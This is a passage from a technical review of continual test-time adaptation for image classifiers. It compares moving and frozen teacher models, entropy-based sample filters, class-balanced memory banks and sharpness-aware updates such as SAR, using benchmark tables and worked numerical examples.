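Moving teachers often look better than frozen ones on a single pass. On one pass of ImageNet-C, CoTTA reached 36.8 per cent accuracy with its EMA teacher and 31.7 per cent with a frozen one. On CIFAR-10-C, the EMA teacher was ahead by 13.6 points. Anyone who tested only on standard short streams would have good reason to choose the moving teacher.

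### Slower averaging and later failure

A larger β keeps some of the benefit of a moving teacher for longer. The table shows the average accuracy (%) over 20 passes for different values of β.

| Method and stream | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast, CIFAR-10-C | 79.3 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 85.4 |
| CoTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 14.9 | 55.9 | 68.6 | 78.3 | 68.4 |
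| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 5.4 | 18.8 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| CoTTA, ImageNet-C | 23.6 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 35.4 |

At β = 0.9999, three of the four combinations beat the frozen teacher. But when Sójka and colleagues extended the CoTTA test to 100 passes, the same slow teacher fell below the frozen one. They identify this stream as ImageNet-C in the main text but as CIFAR-10-C in the appendix and figure caption. Either way, the best β depends on the length of the stream, which is not known in advance in deployment. The share of the source weights is also a poor predictor of when the teacher will fail. It was already below 1 per cent after 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C, when the moving teacher was still about ten points ahead.

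### Inputs that the source model had right

A model's average accuracy can rise during adaptation even as it loses some of its original abilities. Sójka and colleagues measure this loss with the negative flip rate, the share of all inputs that the source model classifies correctly but the adapted model gets wrong. This rate grew over the stream in most of their experiments with EMA teachers, but with frozen teachers it stayed level on every benchmark.

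The flip rate also rose steadily for CoTTA on repeated ImageNet-C, where its accuracy was excellent. Sójka and colleagues take this as a sign that CoTTA would eventually fail there too, which is plausible but unproven. The source model classifies 18 per cent of these images correctly, so the flip rate cannot exceed 18 per cent. A model that newly classifies another 40 per cent correctly would be far more accurate than the source model even if it misclassified every image the source model got right. Measuring the flip rate also requires true labels, so it cannot be used to detect collapse during deployment.

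Sójka and colleagues used 150 images to track the effective rank of the student's features, which is roughly the number of independent directions the features use. In four of the six failures they examined at batch size 64, the rank fell sharply, for example by half. It stayed high when the teacher was frozen.

### What a frozen teacher costs

Freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy by 17.4 points on repeated ImageNet-C and 11.0 on repeated ImageNet-R. A frozen teacher's targets can't improve, even when adaptation is going well. Sójka and colleagues tried a compromise in which the teacher is updated during the first pass and then stays fixed, so any error it picks up in that pass remains in the targets. This raised CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 35.4 to 45.0 per cent, but cut it on DomainNet-126 from 56.0 to 49.1, below the source model's 54.7.

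Three small-batch runs with frozen teachers still scored at least one point below the source model. On DomainNet-126, CoTTA scored 50.3 per cent and PETAL 50.7. On CCC-Medium, PETAL scored 13.9 against the source model's 16.8. Drift is probably not the main cause of the losses on DomainNet-126, because TestBN, which has no drift, scored 49.6 there.

On CCC-Medium with batches of 64, none of the four frozen-teacher methods beat TestBN's 27.3 per cent, while RDumb scored 37.0 on the same stream. With batches of 10, frozen CoTTA and RoTTA beat TestBN by 3.2 and 0.9 points respectively. The bare contrastive loss scored 31.8 per cent, against 23.6 for the complete AdaContrast. One likely reason is that AdaContrast blends normalisation statistics over time, while the bare version recomputed them for each batch.

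Learning from the frozen teacher usually helps. Sójka and colleagues switched off the gradient updates and kept only the changes to normalisation. Across the four repeated streams, two batch sizes and four methods, the full version matched or beat the version without gradient updates in 26 of 32 cases. CoTTA was the exception, doing worse on average with the updates. On CIFAR-10-C its student scored 68.3 per cent, 10.8 points less than TestBN.

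### The case for a moving teacher

*Robust Test Time Adaptation* (Yuan, 2023) reports how RoTTA's error on CIFAR-100-C depends on 1 − β, the rate at which the teacher follows the student.

| Rate | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (%) | 44.8 | 39.1 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 37.6 | 43.6 |

Updating the teacher too slowly did almost as much harm as updating it too fast, which supports a moving teacher. But the sweep's best error, 35.0 per cent, is close to RoTTA's first-pass error in the tests by Hoang and colleagues. RoTTA's error then more than doubled over 20 passes, so the sweep probably shows the best update rate for a short stream.

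Three years before the work on frozen teachers, Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023) argued in *AR-TTA* that weight averaging makes pseudo-labels less noisy and prevents sudden changes in the weights. Their method keeps 2,000 labelled training images, mixes them into every batch, and moves the normalisation statistics away from their stored values only as far as the shift requires. On a simulated driving stream of 380,667 images, with batches of 10, it scored 94.8 per cent, against 93.5 for the source model and 77.4 for CoTTA. A moving teacher can work on a fairly long stream, but without the stored images the method scored 92.4, just below the source model.

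Evidence against unaided averaging also comes from outside Sójka's group. In *Universal Test Time Adaptation*, Marsden and colleagues (2024) found that every method they tested reduced the error on ImageNet-C with 5,000 images per corruption, but only a few stayed stable with 50,000. In the supplement, they alternated corrupted images with clean ones. CoTTA's error on the clean images rose after each corruption, while EATA and ROID, which pull the weights towards those of the source model, largely avoided this.

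### Controlled and dual teachers

Recent designs try to make the teacher follow the student only when this helps. Roy and colleagues first show that no single β suits every condition. They varied β between 0.8 and 0.999 in RMT, another teacher-student method, on ImageNet-C. At the mildest severity β hardly mattered, at the highest severity large values worked better, and the best value differed between corruptions. Their method, DMSE, sets β from the student's average entropy e on each batch:

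β = min(β_min + κ · e, 1)

where κ is a scaling constant. Uncertain predictions slow the teacher down and can freeze it completely, while confident ones let it follow the student more quickly.

The rule has a weakness, because collapse also makes predictions confident. As the student collapses, e falls and β drops towards its minimum, so the teacher follows the student fastest when it should not follow at all. To prevent this, DMSE resets the teacher to the source weights when entropy falls below a threshold, but this trigger misses the same cases as SAR's.

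Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CTTA-T*, take nearly the opposite approach for models that process text. They measure how far the main directions of variation in the data have moved, and call this distance d. Their objective leads to the update

θ′ ← d · θ + (1 − d) · θ′

so the teacher follows the student more closely after a large shift, whereas DMSE slows the teacher down when a shift makes predictions uncertain. Which is right depends on whether the student is learning the new conditions or accumulating errors, and neither entropy nor distance reveals that reliably. CTTA-T also restores some of the teacher's own weights at random, which CoTTA does not do.

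*SloMo-Fast* (Iftee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) uses two teachers, mainly to handle conditions that recur. The fast teacher is an ordinary EMA of the student. The slow teacher updates its normalisation layers by gradient steps, with random restoration, and the student trains on the predictions of both. The average error over 11 settings was 34.7 per cent, at least 1.5 points lower than that of the competing methods. Restoration limits the slow teacher's expected drift, but its training relies on class averages of the fast teacher's features, so errors can still pass from the student to both teachers.

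PeTTA, whose teacher updates more slowly as the features diverge from the source, can do well over 20 repeated passes and still do badly on a stream without repetition. In the comparison by Sójka and colleagues, it scored 83.7 per cent on repeated CIFAR-10-C and 36.9 on repeated ImageNet-C, but 13.4 on CCC-Medium, below the source model's 16.8. Lim and colleagues had measured 19.4 per cent for PeTTA on the CCC-Medium runs of the same speed.

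### What a frozen teacher bounds

A frozen teacher limits how wrong the targets can become. With TestBN statistics, the target for a given batch stays the same throughout adaptation, apart from random changes to the input, so a bad update to the student cannot make later targets worse.

It can also help a collapsed student recover. Suppose a student predicts probabilities of 0.999, 0.0005 and 0.0005 for three classes, and the frozen teacher's target is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The gradient on the leading logit is 0.999 − 0.5, or about 0.5, so a gradient descent step lowers that logit. The entropy gradient for the same prediction is about 65 times smaller and pushes the logit further up. An EMA teacher provides this correction only until it follows the student into collapse.

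The student's weights can still drift without limit, because the targets constrain the student only on the images it receives. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 10, the accuracy of RoTTA with a frozen teacher fell from 32.9 to 4.1 per cent on repeated ImageNet-C, and at 50 times the original rate it was 2.1 per cent. They found a similar failure in segmentation on a simulated drive from day to night. At the default learning rate, CoTTA's overlap score was 60.8 with a frozen teacher and 50.9 with an EMA teacher, compared with 58.4 for the source model. At 100 times that rate, the frozen version scored only 21.6.

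The result is similar when the teacher is a stronger model. Chen (2026), in *Test Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, blends the predictions of a frozen vision-language model with those of the adapting model and reports a 10.55 per cent gain over CoTTA on ImageNet-C. Even so, Chen's pseudo-code includes a reset threshold and a stored anchor for the adapting weights.

A frozen teacher does not guarantee that accuracy stays at or above the source model's. Sójka and colleagues ran the four methods on five other networks, with learning rates tuned for the original versions on short streams. Of the 20 combinations, 16 ended below the source model with EMA teachers and six with frozen teachers. One of the six was CoTTA on a group-normalised ResNet-26. It scored 61.6 per cent on repeated CIFAR-10-C, against 67.3 for the source model, despite fixed targets and random restoration of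 the student's weights.

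## Filtering out unreliable samples

A frozen teacher keeps the training targets from getting worse, but the student still learns from every image, including those that the teacher misclassifies. Sample filtering excludes images with unreliable predictions from the update, although the model still classifies them. Because the test images have no labels, the filter has to estimate reliability from the model's own outputs.

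### The rule in ETA and EATA

ETA puts each image through two tests before it applies Tent's entropy loss. EATA uses the same tests and adds its Fisher penalty on drift. An image passes the entropy test if the entropy E of its prediction is below a threshold E₀, set at 0.4 · ln(number of classes). Images that pass receive a weight of

w = exp(E₀ − E)

With 1,000 classes, the highest possible entropy is 6.91 and the threshold E₀ is 2.76. If the model gives one class a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, the entropy is 1.88 and the image passes with a weight of exp(0.88), or 2.4. If the leading class has a probability of only 0.5 and the rest is again spread evenly, the entropy is 4.15 and ETA skips the image. The leading probability alone does not decide the result, since a prediction split equally among 15 classes has an entropy of 2.71 and passes, although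 no class has more than 7 per cent.

The similarity test skips images whose predictions resemble recent ones. ETA keeps a running average m of the predictions it has learned from, in which each new batch counts for 10 per cent. It skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and m is 0.05 or more. If m is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the accepted prediction above has a similarity of 0.04 and passes, while the prediction split among 15 classes has a similarity of 0.12 and fails. If the accepted prediction's leading class already has 0.2 per cent of m, twice an even share, its similarity rises to 0.07 and ETA skips the image.

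*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* presents the similarity test as a way to avoid redundant computation, but the test also limits how often one class can drive the updates. This limit doesn't apply within a batch, because ETA compares each image only with earlier batches. If the predictions for all 64 images in a batch favour a class that is rare in m, all 64 can pass the test.

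The same paper tested the two parts on 50,000 images with Gaussian noise.

| Version | Error, severity 3 (%) | Images used | Error, severity 5 (%) | Images used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter (Tent) | 45.3 | 50,000 | 71.6 | 50,000 |
| Entropy test and weights | 43.0 | 37,943 | 65.7 | 26,694 |
| Both tests | 42.6 | 29,051 | 65.0 | 19,121 |

The entropy test and its weights account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the filter cannot repair distorted normalisation statistics. With one image per batch, ETA's accuracy on images with strong Gaussian noise was 0.1 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the source model. Adapting on a sliding window of the latest 64 images raised ETA's accuracy to 32.4 per cent.

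### Why filtering should prevent collapse

Filtering is meant to remove the updates most likely to be wrong, since uncertain predictions give unreliable gradients. In the Gaussian analysis by Hoang and colleagues, this would lower the error share ε_t that causes two classes to merge.

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* supports filtering with an experiment in which Tent adapted on only part of the data, chosen by entropy, and then classified all of it. Adapting on low-entropy images helped more than adapting on high-entropy ones, and adapting on the most uncertain images lowered accuracy. On a stream of 750,000 images that mixed all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, the paper's method, EATA, reached 26.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 18.0 for the source model and 2.3 for Tent.

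These results show that filtering can help. However, it can prevent collapse on a long stream only if low entropy indicates a correct prediction, this remains true as the weights change, and a threshold chosen in advance suits the unseen stream.

### Confident mistakes

A model that relies on a misleading cue can make wrong predictions with low entropy. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) demonstrates this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which researchers can control how often each type of bird appears against each background. In the group of images with the worst accuracy, the quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. On its confident mistakes, the model attended more to the background than to the bird. Entropy-based adaptation methods lowered accuracy in the worst group below the source model's.

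The paper explains the harm with a linear classifier that scores an image from a list of factors v, such as shape and background. An entropy step on an image moves the classifier's weights in proportion to ŷ · v, where ŷ is +1 or −1 according to the predicted class. The step narrows the gap between the average scores of the two classes if

ŷ · v · (average v of class +1 − average v of class −1) < 0

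Suppose that waterbirds (class +1) average 0.7 on shape and 0.3 on background, and landbirds average 0.3 and 0.7, because most waterbirds in the stream stand on land. The difference between the class averages is (0.4, −0.4). The model classifies two images as waterbirds, with factors (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). If it weights both factors equally, the images have the same score and the same entropy, so any entropy threshold keeps both or rejects both. The dot product of an image's factors with the class difference is +0.28 for the first image, whose update separates the classes, and −0.28 for the second, whose update draws them together.

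The same paper's method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), adds a score based on shape. It distorts the object, for example by cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a score of 0.6 and suggests that the prediction depended on shape. A fall from 0.8 to 0.75 gives a score of 0.05, so the model was probably using colour, texture or background. DeYO learns only from images with low entropy and a high score, and gives more weight to those with the lowest entropy and highest scores. On Waterbirds, it had higher worst-group accuracy than the source model.

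A fully collapsed model predicts the same class for the shuffled image as for the original, so DeYO's score is close to zero and the model stops learning. That prevents further damage but does not restore the weights. The score also relies on shape being the reliable cue, which is not true of every kind of image.

### Class-balanced memory banks

A memory bank can correct a batch in which most images belong to one class, which filters that judge images one by one cannot do. It stores selected images from the stream, limits how many it holds for each predicted class, and supplies the training batches. With 64 places and ten classes, it would hold six or seven images of each class, even during a long run of dog images. In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues list RoTTA, which admits images by their uncertainty, and SoTTA, which admits them by confidence. They warn that such filters may discard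 useful hard images when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

The class labels in the bank are the model's own pseudo-labels. If the model calls many dogs deer, those dogs fill the places meant for deer, and the bank looks balanced when it isn't. If the model predicts only one class, there is nothing to balance. Balance is also harder with 1,000 classes, because 64 places cannot hold even one image of each. In 2026 tests by Lim and colleagues, RoTTA performed worse than the source model at all three CCC difficulties.

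### Softer losses

Other methods change the loss instead of excluding images. *REALM* (Seto, Theobald and colleagues, 2023) shows that EATA's entropy test amounts to capping the loss, which rises with entropy up to E₀ and is flat beyond it, so images above the threshold have no gradient. The paper argues that skipping images can bias the updates towards some classes and slow adaptation at the start, because each image in the stream is seen only once. REALM's loss flattens gradually, so uncertain images keep a small influence, and the method adjusts the threshold as it adapts.

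Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, let the model express doubt. They treat the exponential of each logit z_k as evidence for class k and add up the evidence, S = Σ exp(z_k). With K classes, the belief in each class and the remaining uncertainty are

b_k = (exp(z_k) − 1)/S and u = K/S

These K + 1 values add up to 1, and COME minimises their entropy instead of the ordinary entropy. With three classes, the uncertainty u is 0.13 for logits (3, 1, 0) and 0.05 for logits (4, 2, 1), although softmax gives the leading class 84 per cent in both cases. The model can lower this loss by raising u towards 1, without becoming confident in any class.

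A confident source model would still tend to increase the belief in one class, so COME also treats the length of the logit vector as a constant when it computes the gradient. A step then can't lower the loss by inflating the logits, which is one of the two shortcuts described in *ZeroSiam*. The model can still take the other shortcut, aligning every image with the same dominant class. COME's stated aim is to keep u near the source model's value, but its loss uses the length of the adapting model's current logits, so the reference point moves.

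In *COME*, Zhang and colleagues adapted a model to images with heavy snow. Tent's accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed, while COME's improved steadily. Tent still collapsed when they added a filter that discarded images with entropy above a hand-tuned threshold.

*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) uses a different signal, the order of several entropies. The method, REM, hides progressively larger parts of each image, which makes the image harder to classify. It brings the predictions for the different versions closer together but preserves the order of their entropies, so that predictions for harder versions stay less certain. A collapsed model would be equally certain about every version, so preserving this order should help the model resist collapse.

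### The filter drifts with the model

In nearly all these methods, the model being adapted also produces the entropies, scores or pseudo-labels that determine what it learns from, so its errors can affect that selection. Entropy minimisation lowers the entropy of predictions, including wrong ones, so more images pass a fixed threshold as adaptation continues.

A slight increase in the scale of the logits can let an unreliable prediction through the filter. In the worked example, ETA skipped a prediction whose leading class had a probability of 0.5. If adaptation multiplies all the logits by 1.2, that probability rises to 0.8, and the image passes the filter with a weight of 2.4. The prediction is no more likely to be correct, because the ranking of the classes has not changed.

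*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the researchers who developed EATA, reports that EATA's entropy loss keeps raising confidence even on images that are inherently uncertain. The revised method, EATA-C, keeps the sample filter but trains the full network to make predictions consistent with those of randomly chosen parts of itself. It also raises the entropy of predictions for images on which the predicted labels differ.

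Two measurements suggest that confidence becomes less informative during adaptation. In the snow experiment in *COME*, the false positive rate, which is how often untrustworthy predictions pass as trustworthy, fell briefly under Tent and then rose quickly. Filtering did not remove the problem. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* reports the area under the ROC curve for tumour detection, which is the chance that a random tumour image gets a higher tumour score than a random normal one. Tent lowered it from 97.0 to 93.9 per cent on images from new hospitals, although accuracy rose by half a point. An entropy filter lets through the errors that keep a high confidence after adaptation.

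A frozen copy of the source model could supply the entropies instead, which would keep the filter fixed. But the filter would be only as reliable as the source model, which is almost always wrong on CCC-Hard.

### Results on long streams

ETA is the best test of filtering on its own because it has no other safeguard. In tests by Press and colleagues, it looked stable on CIN-C but scored 1.1 per cent on CCC-Medium, against 17.3 per cent for the source model. The filter helped greatly on CCC-Easy, where ETA scored 41.4 per cent and Tent scored 3.9 per cent, but ETA scored slightly lower than Tent on CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. The filter delayed failure for most or all of the easy streams but gave no lasting protection on the harder ones.

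In the 2026 replication by Lim and colleagues, ETA averaged 19.0 per cent on CCC-Medium, about two points above the source model. The spread across the nine runs was 6.9 points, so some runs probably ended below the source model. On CCC-Hard, even the average was below the source model's.

Lim and colleagues also replaced the entropy loss in three methods with COME. Each cell shows accuracy (%) without and then with COME.

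| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.24 → 6.34 | 19.03 → 0.56 | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| EATA | 49.52 → 46.67 | 39.19 → 36.63 | 0.82 → 0.80 |
| ROID | 49.88 → 0.12 | 40.47 → 0.13 | 12.48 → 0.12 |

COME lowered accuracy in all nine comparisons, and ROID fell to chance level. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a mechanism against collapse. That explanation fits ETA, but ROID averages its weights with the source weights at every step and still failed. COME may interact badly with the other parts of ROID's loss, though nobody has tested this. EATA's Fisher penalty limited the drop in accuracy on the two easier streams.

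On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, REM scored 66.2 per cent on CCC-Easy and 58.0 on CCC-Medium, compared with 54.9 and 41.7 for the source model. These were the highest scores in that comparison, ahead of ROID with adaptive resets. On CCC-Hard, however, REM averaged 11.0 per cent, below the source model's 14.8. The spread was 9.9 points, so REM apparently worked on some runs and collapsed on others.

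### Thresholds for an unseen stream

The factor of 0.4 in E₀ comes from short tests. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* tried factors from 0.20 to 0.55 on 50,000 images with Gaussian noise and found the best accuracy between 0.4 and 0.5. Lower factors left too few images to learn from, and higher factors let in harmful images.

Too high a value does far more harm on the much longer CCC streams, where EATA had near-chance accuracy at a factor of 0.7 in tests by Press and colleagues. With 1,000 classes, that factor gives a threshold of 4.84, which admits the rejected prediction above and even one split equally among 125 classes. The best value also changed, with RDumb improving at factors of 0.2 and 0.3, in the range where the short test had found too little learning. Tuning did not improve EATA.

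The right similarity threshold depends on the number of classes. A fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.03 to an average prediction spread evenly over 1,000 classes, but 0.32 to one spread evenly over ten. The ImageNet setting of 0.05 would therefore block nearly every image on CIFAR-10-C, where EATA uses 0.4. A user can calculate this similarity in advance, but the right entropy threshold is harder to find because it depends on how confident the model is when it is wrong, and measuring that requires labels from the stream.

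### Prediction bias in medical images

Filtering also faces errors that existed before adaptation. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (June 2026) studies these with two sets of tissue images, one set of mammograms and one set of brain scans. The researchers trained models on images from some hospitals, cancer types or collections and adapted them to images from others. They tested the final adapted model on a held-out 20 per cent of each new set, so a good average early in the stream could not hide a late collapse.

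Changed conditions can push the features of one class across a fixed decision boundary, so the predictions favour another class from the start. The table shows the percentage of images assigned to a single class under Tent.

| Shift | Class | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, hospital 2 to 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Breast tissue, hospital 2 to 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
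| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

Adaptation reduced a mild bias but worsened a strong one until the model collapsed. Even before adaptation, the source model labelled at least 35 of every 100 images from hospital 5 as normal when they showed tumours.

The study offers an explanation for why entropy filtering can still work. Uncertain images lie near the decision boundary, and after a shift many images in this region have crossed it. Skipping uncertain images removes wrong labels from the update and opens a gap that helps the classes separate again. But images that have moved far past the boundary have low entropy and pass the filter. The skipped images may also be the most informative about the shift, and discarding them is harmful when data are scarce, as in the brain-scan set, which has only 1,146 scans.

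The table shows balanced accuracy (%), which weights every class equally, for a group-normalised ResNet-50. It omits the brain scans because DeYO's image distortions do not work on three-dimensional data.

| Method | Tissue, four cancer types | Mammograms | Breast tissue, five hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 86.6 | 59.4 | 87.4 |
| Tent | 88.5 | 58.8 | 87.9 |
| SAR | 86.6 | 59.4 | 87.4 |
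| DeYO | 76.1 | 60.9 | 92.7 |
| DSBR | 89.9 | 62.7 | 96.5 |

DeYO gained 5.3 points over the source model on breast tissue. But across cancer types it lost 10.5 points, while Tent, which has no filter, gained 1.9. One possible reason is that tissue images don't show a single object, so shape may be a less reliable guide than it is for images of birds.

SAR, which uses the same entropy test as EATA, matched the source model exactly on all three sets, probably because of its settings. With two classes, E₀ is 0.28, so SAR learns only from images it classifies with a leading probability above about 92 per cent. It resets when the average entropy of these images falls below 0.2, which must happen almost constantly because none of them can have an entropy above 0.28. SAR would then undo nearly every update.

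The study's own method, DSBR, reweights images instead of filtering them. It divides each image's entropy loss by K · P, where K is the number of classes and P is the recent share of images assigned to the same class. If the model classifies 85 per cent of images as normal, each of those gets a weight of 0.59 and each predicted tumour a weight of 3.3. DSBR had the highest average gain over the source model, at 4.2 points, and avoided the collapses to 50 per cent accuracy that occurred with Tent on many pairs of hospitals. It still relies on the model's own predictions to estimate P, and the researchers accept that the estimate can fail when the stream really does contain more of some classes. The breast-tissue runs lasted about 2,300 steps on average, far fewer than a CCC run, so they do not show how DSBR performs on a long stream.

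### A lower error rate without a limit

Filtering reduces how often the model learns from wrong predictions, which explains the higher accuracy on short streams and the delayed collapse on CCC-Easy, but it does not limit the total number of errors. In its original tests on ImageNet-C, ETA learned from 52 per cent of the images. At that rate, about 3.9 million images would pass the filter in one CCC run, and if a tenth of them had wrong predictions, the model would learn from 390,000 errors. A stream twice as long would double that number, even if the filter never became looser.

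A skipped image also leaves the weights unchanged, so a filter cannot undo earlier damage. If the similarity test rejects every image after the model has collapsed, the weights stop drifting but the model stays collapsed. Filters therefore don't limit how far the weights drift or how long a failure lasts, and they don't guarantee a minimum accuracy.

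## Sharpness-aware updates

An entropy filter removes uncertain images, but some that remain have large gradients and can move the weights a long way in one step. SAR, by Niu and colleagues, therefore changes the update as well as the selection of images. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique from supervised training that looks for weights around which the loss changes little.

### Sharp and flat regions

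Every setting of the adapted weights θ gives a batch of images some average entropy. In a sharp region, a small change in the weights raises this entropy steeply, while in a flat region it makes little difference. SAR replaces the entropy E(θ) with the highest entropy that any weight change of length ρ or less can produce:

E_SA(θ) = max E(θ + ε), over all changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The gap between E_SA and E measures sharpness. Lowering E_SA requires lowering the entropy across a whole neighbourhood of weights. Niu and colleagues reason that if a misleading image then moves the weights within that neighbourhood, the predictions should barely change.

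### The update step by step

Finding the exact maximum at every step would be slow, so SAR estimates it with one extra gradient.

1. It discards images whose entropy is above the filter's threshold.
2. It computes the gradient g of the remaining images' entropy.
3. It shifts the weights a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρ · g/‖g‖. The default ρ is 0.05.
4. It computes a second gradient g′ at the shifted weights.
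5. It goes back to the original weights and applies the second gradient there: θ ← θ − η · g′.

A classifier with two classes and one adjustable weight θ shows the effect. For an image that multiplies θ by a number a, the two logits differ by aθ. The entropy peaks at 0.69 when θ is 0 and falls on both sides. A larger a makes the peak narrower and the slopes steeper. The gradient of the entropy with respect to θ is −a · aθ · p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class.

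The table follows two images with the same logit difference of 3.5. Each has a leading probability of 97 per cent and an entropy of 0.13, which is below the filter's two-class threshold of 0.28, so both pass. The step size is 0.001, which SAR uses for vision transformers, and the example leaves out momentum.

| | Gentle curve (a = 10) | Steep curve (a = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight θ | 0.350 | 0.035 |
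| Gradient at θ | −1.0 | −10.0 |
| Weight after the uphill shift | 0.300 | −0.015 |
| Gradient at the shifted weight | −1.4 | +22.4 |
| New weight after a plain entropy step | 0.3510 | 0.0450 |
| New weight after SAR's step | 0.3514 | 0.0126 |

On the gentle curve, SAR's update is almost the same as that of plain entropy minimisation. On the steep curve, the shift moves the weight past zero, where the model predicts the other class and the gradient has the opposite sign. A plain step would make the model more confident, but SAR's step cuts the leading probability from 97 to 78 per cent. The entropy rises to 0.53, so the filter would reject this image next time.

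The second gradient is larger than the first in both cases, so SAR does not cap the size of an update as gradient clipping does. The shift is also only an estimate of where entropy is highest within 0.05. On the steep curve that point is at zero, and the shift goes past it.

### Which images the update is for

Niu and colleagues compared the entropy of test images with the length of their gradients. An entropy filter removes the high-entropy images, including many with large gradients. Of the images that remain, those with small gradients are safe to learn from, but an entropy threshold cannot separate them from those with large gradients.

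SAR needs two forward and two backward passes for every image it learns from, but it learns from relatively few images. With a group-normalised ResNet-50 and 50,000 images with strong Gaussian noise, it learned from 12,710 of them, and the run took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent.

SAR also freezes the top of the network. Like Tent, it adapts the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, but not those in the last of the four layer groups in a ResNet-50 or the last three blocks of the vision transformer.

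### Normalisation layers

Niu and colleagues designed SAR for networks with group or layer normalisation because Tent failed badly with batch normalisation on mixed corruptions, very small batches and images sorted by class. Larger batches only partly solve the problem. On the mixture of 15 corruptions at the highest severity, increasing the batch size from 64 to 1,024 images raised Tent's accuracy on a batch-normalised ResNet-50 from 2.3 to 16.4 per cent. That was still below the source model's 18.0 per cent and the 42.6 per cent that Tent averaged when it adapted to each corruption separately.

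Tent also had mixed results on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with layer normalisation. On images sorted by class, it raised accuracy from 65.4 to 67.5 per cent at severity 3, but lowered it from 47.7 to 29.4 at severity 5.

### The contribution of each part

The table shows average accuracy (%) on ImageNet-C at the highest severity as SAR's parts are added one by one. The figures come from *Adapt in the Wild*. "Sorted" means images sorted by class, "single" means one image per batch, and "mixed" means a mixture of corruptions.

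| Version | ResNet-50 (group norm), sorted | Single | Mixed | ViT-Base, sorted | Single | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |
| With filter | 31.7 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 53.1 | 50.5 | 55.2 |
| With filter and sharpness term | 37.0 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| With recovery reset (complete SAR) | 37.0 | 34.2 | 38.2 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
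| EATA | 31.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 49.9 | 46.6 | 55.7 |

Complete SAR had higher average accuracy than the source model in all six settings and than EATA in five. The filter alone gained 15.5 points over Tent on average, and the sharpness term added 2.6. Most of the sharpness term's benefit came from a few corruptions on which the filter alone had failed. On the sorted stream, the sharpness term raised the group-normalised ResNet-50's accuracy on fog from 2.4 to 49.3 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the term's average gain in that setting. With single images, it raised the vision transformer's accuracy on shot noise from 4.2 to 37.3 per cent but lowered it on frost from 47.8 to 40.9.

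The filter row probably includes the benefit of freezing the top layers. In the 2023 version of this ablation, plain entropy minimisation scored 33.5 per cent on the mixed stream with the group-normalised ResNet-50, compared with 13.4 for Tent. It also beat Tent in the other five settings, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. If the entropy-minimisation runs froze the top layers, as SAR does, freezing accounts for about 20 points of SAR's 25-point gain over Tent on the mixed stream.

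SAR can also do worse than the source model on individual corruptions even when its average is higher. In the main tests, SAR fell below the source model on four of the 15 corruptions with the group-normalised ResNet-50 on sorted images. On snow it scored 23.9 per cent, compared with 40.4 for the source model.

The radius ρ is easy to set, at least on a short stream. For the vision transformer on sorted images with shot noise, accuracy was 40.3 per cent at ρ = 0.01 and between 47.2 and 47.7 per cent for every value tested from 0.03 to 0.1. The filter alone gave 35.7 per cent.

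### SAR² and the shape of the features

*Adapt in the Wild* extends SAR by watching the feature vectors that enter the last layer. It tracks two quantities. Redundancy adds up the squared correlations between different features, so it is high when many features carry the same information. Inequity measures how strongly the classifier favours some class when it receives the average feature vector:

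I = log K − H(p′)

Here K is the number of classes and H(p′) is the entropy of the prediction for that average vector. I is zero when the classifier treats all classes alike, because the prediction is then uniform, and it approaches log K when one class gets nearly all the probability.

Severe corruption raised both inequity and redundancy before any adaptation. When Tent then collapsed on strong Gaussian noise, inequity grew quickly from early on, and redundancy rose sharply as the model failed. At severity 3, where Tent worked, both stayed within a stable range. In at least five of eight collapses, Tent ended up predicting the class that the average feature vector had favoured before adaptation. This is further evidence that entropy minimisation strengthens an existing bias.

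The extended method, SAR², adds both quantities to the loss as penalties:

L = E_SA + α · R_SA + β · I_SA

Each term gets its own uphill shift, and α and β set the strengths of the penalties. SAR² computes the penalties on class averages because a batch may contain only one image or one class. It stores an average feature vector for each predicted class and uses the stored vector for any class missing from the current batch. It starts updating the model once about 100 classes have stored vectors.

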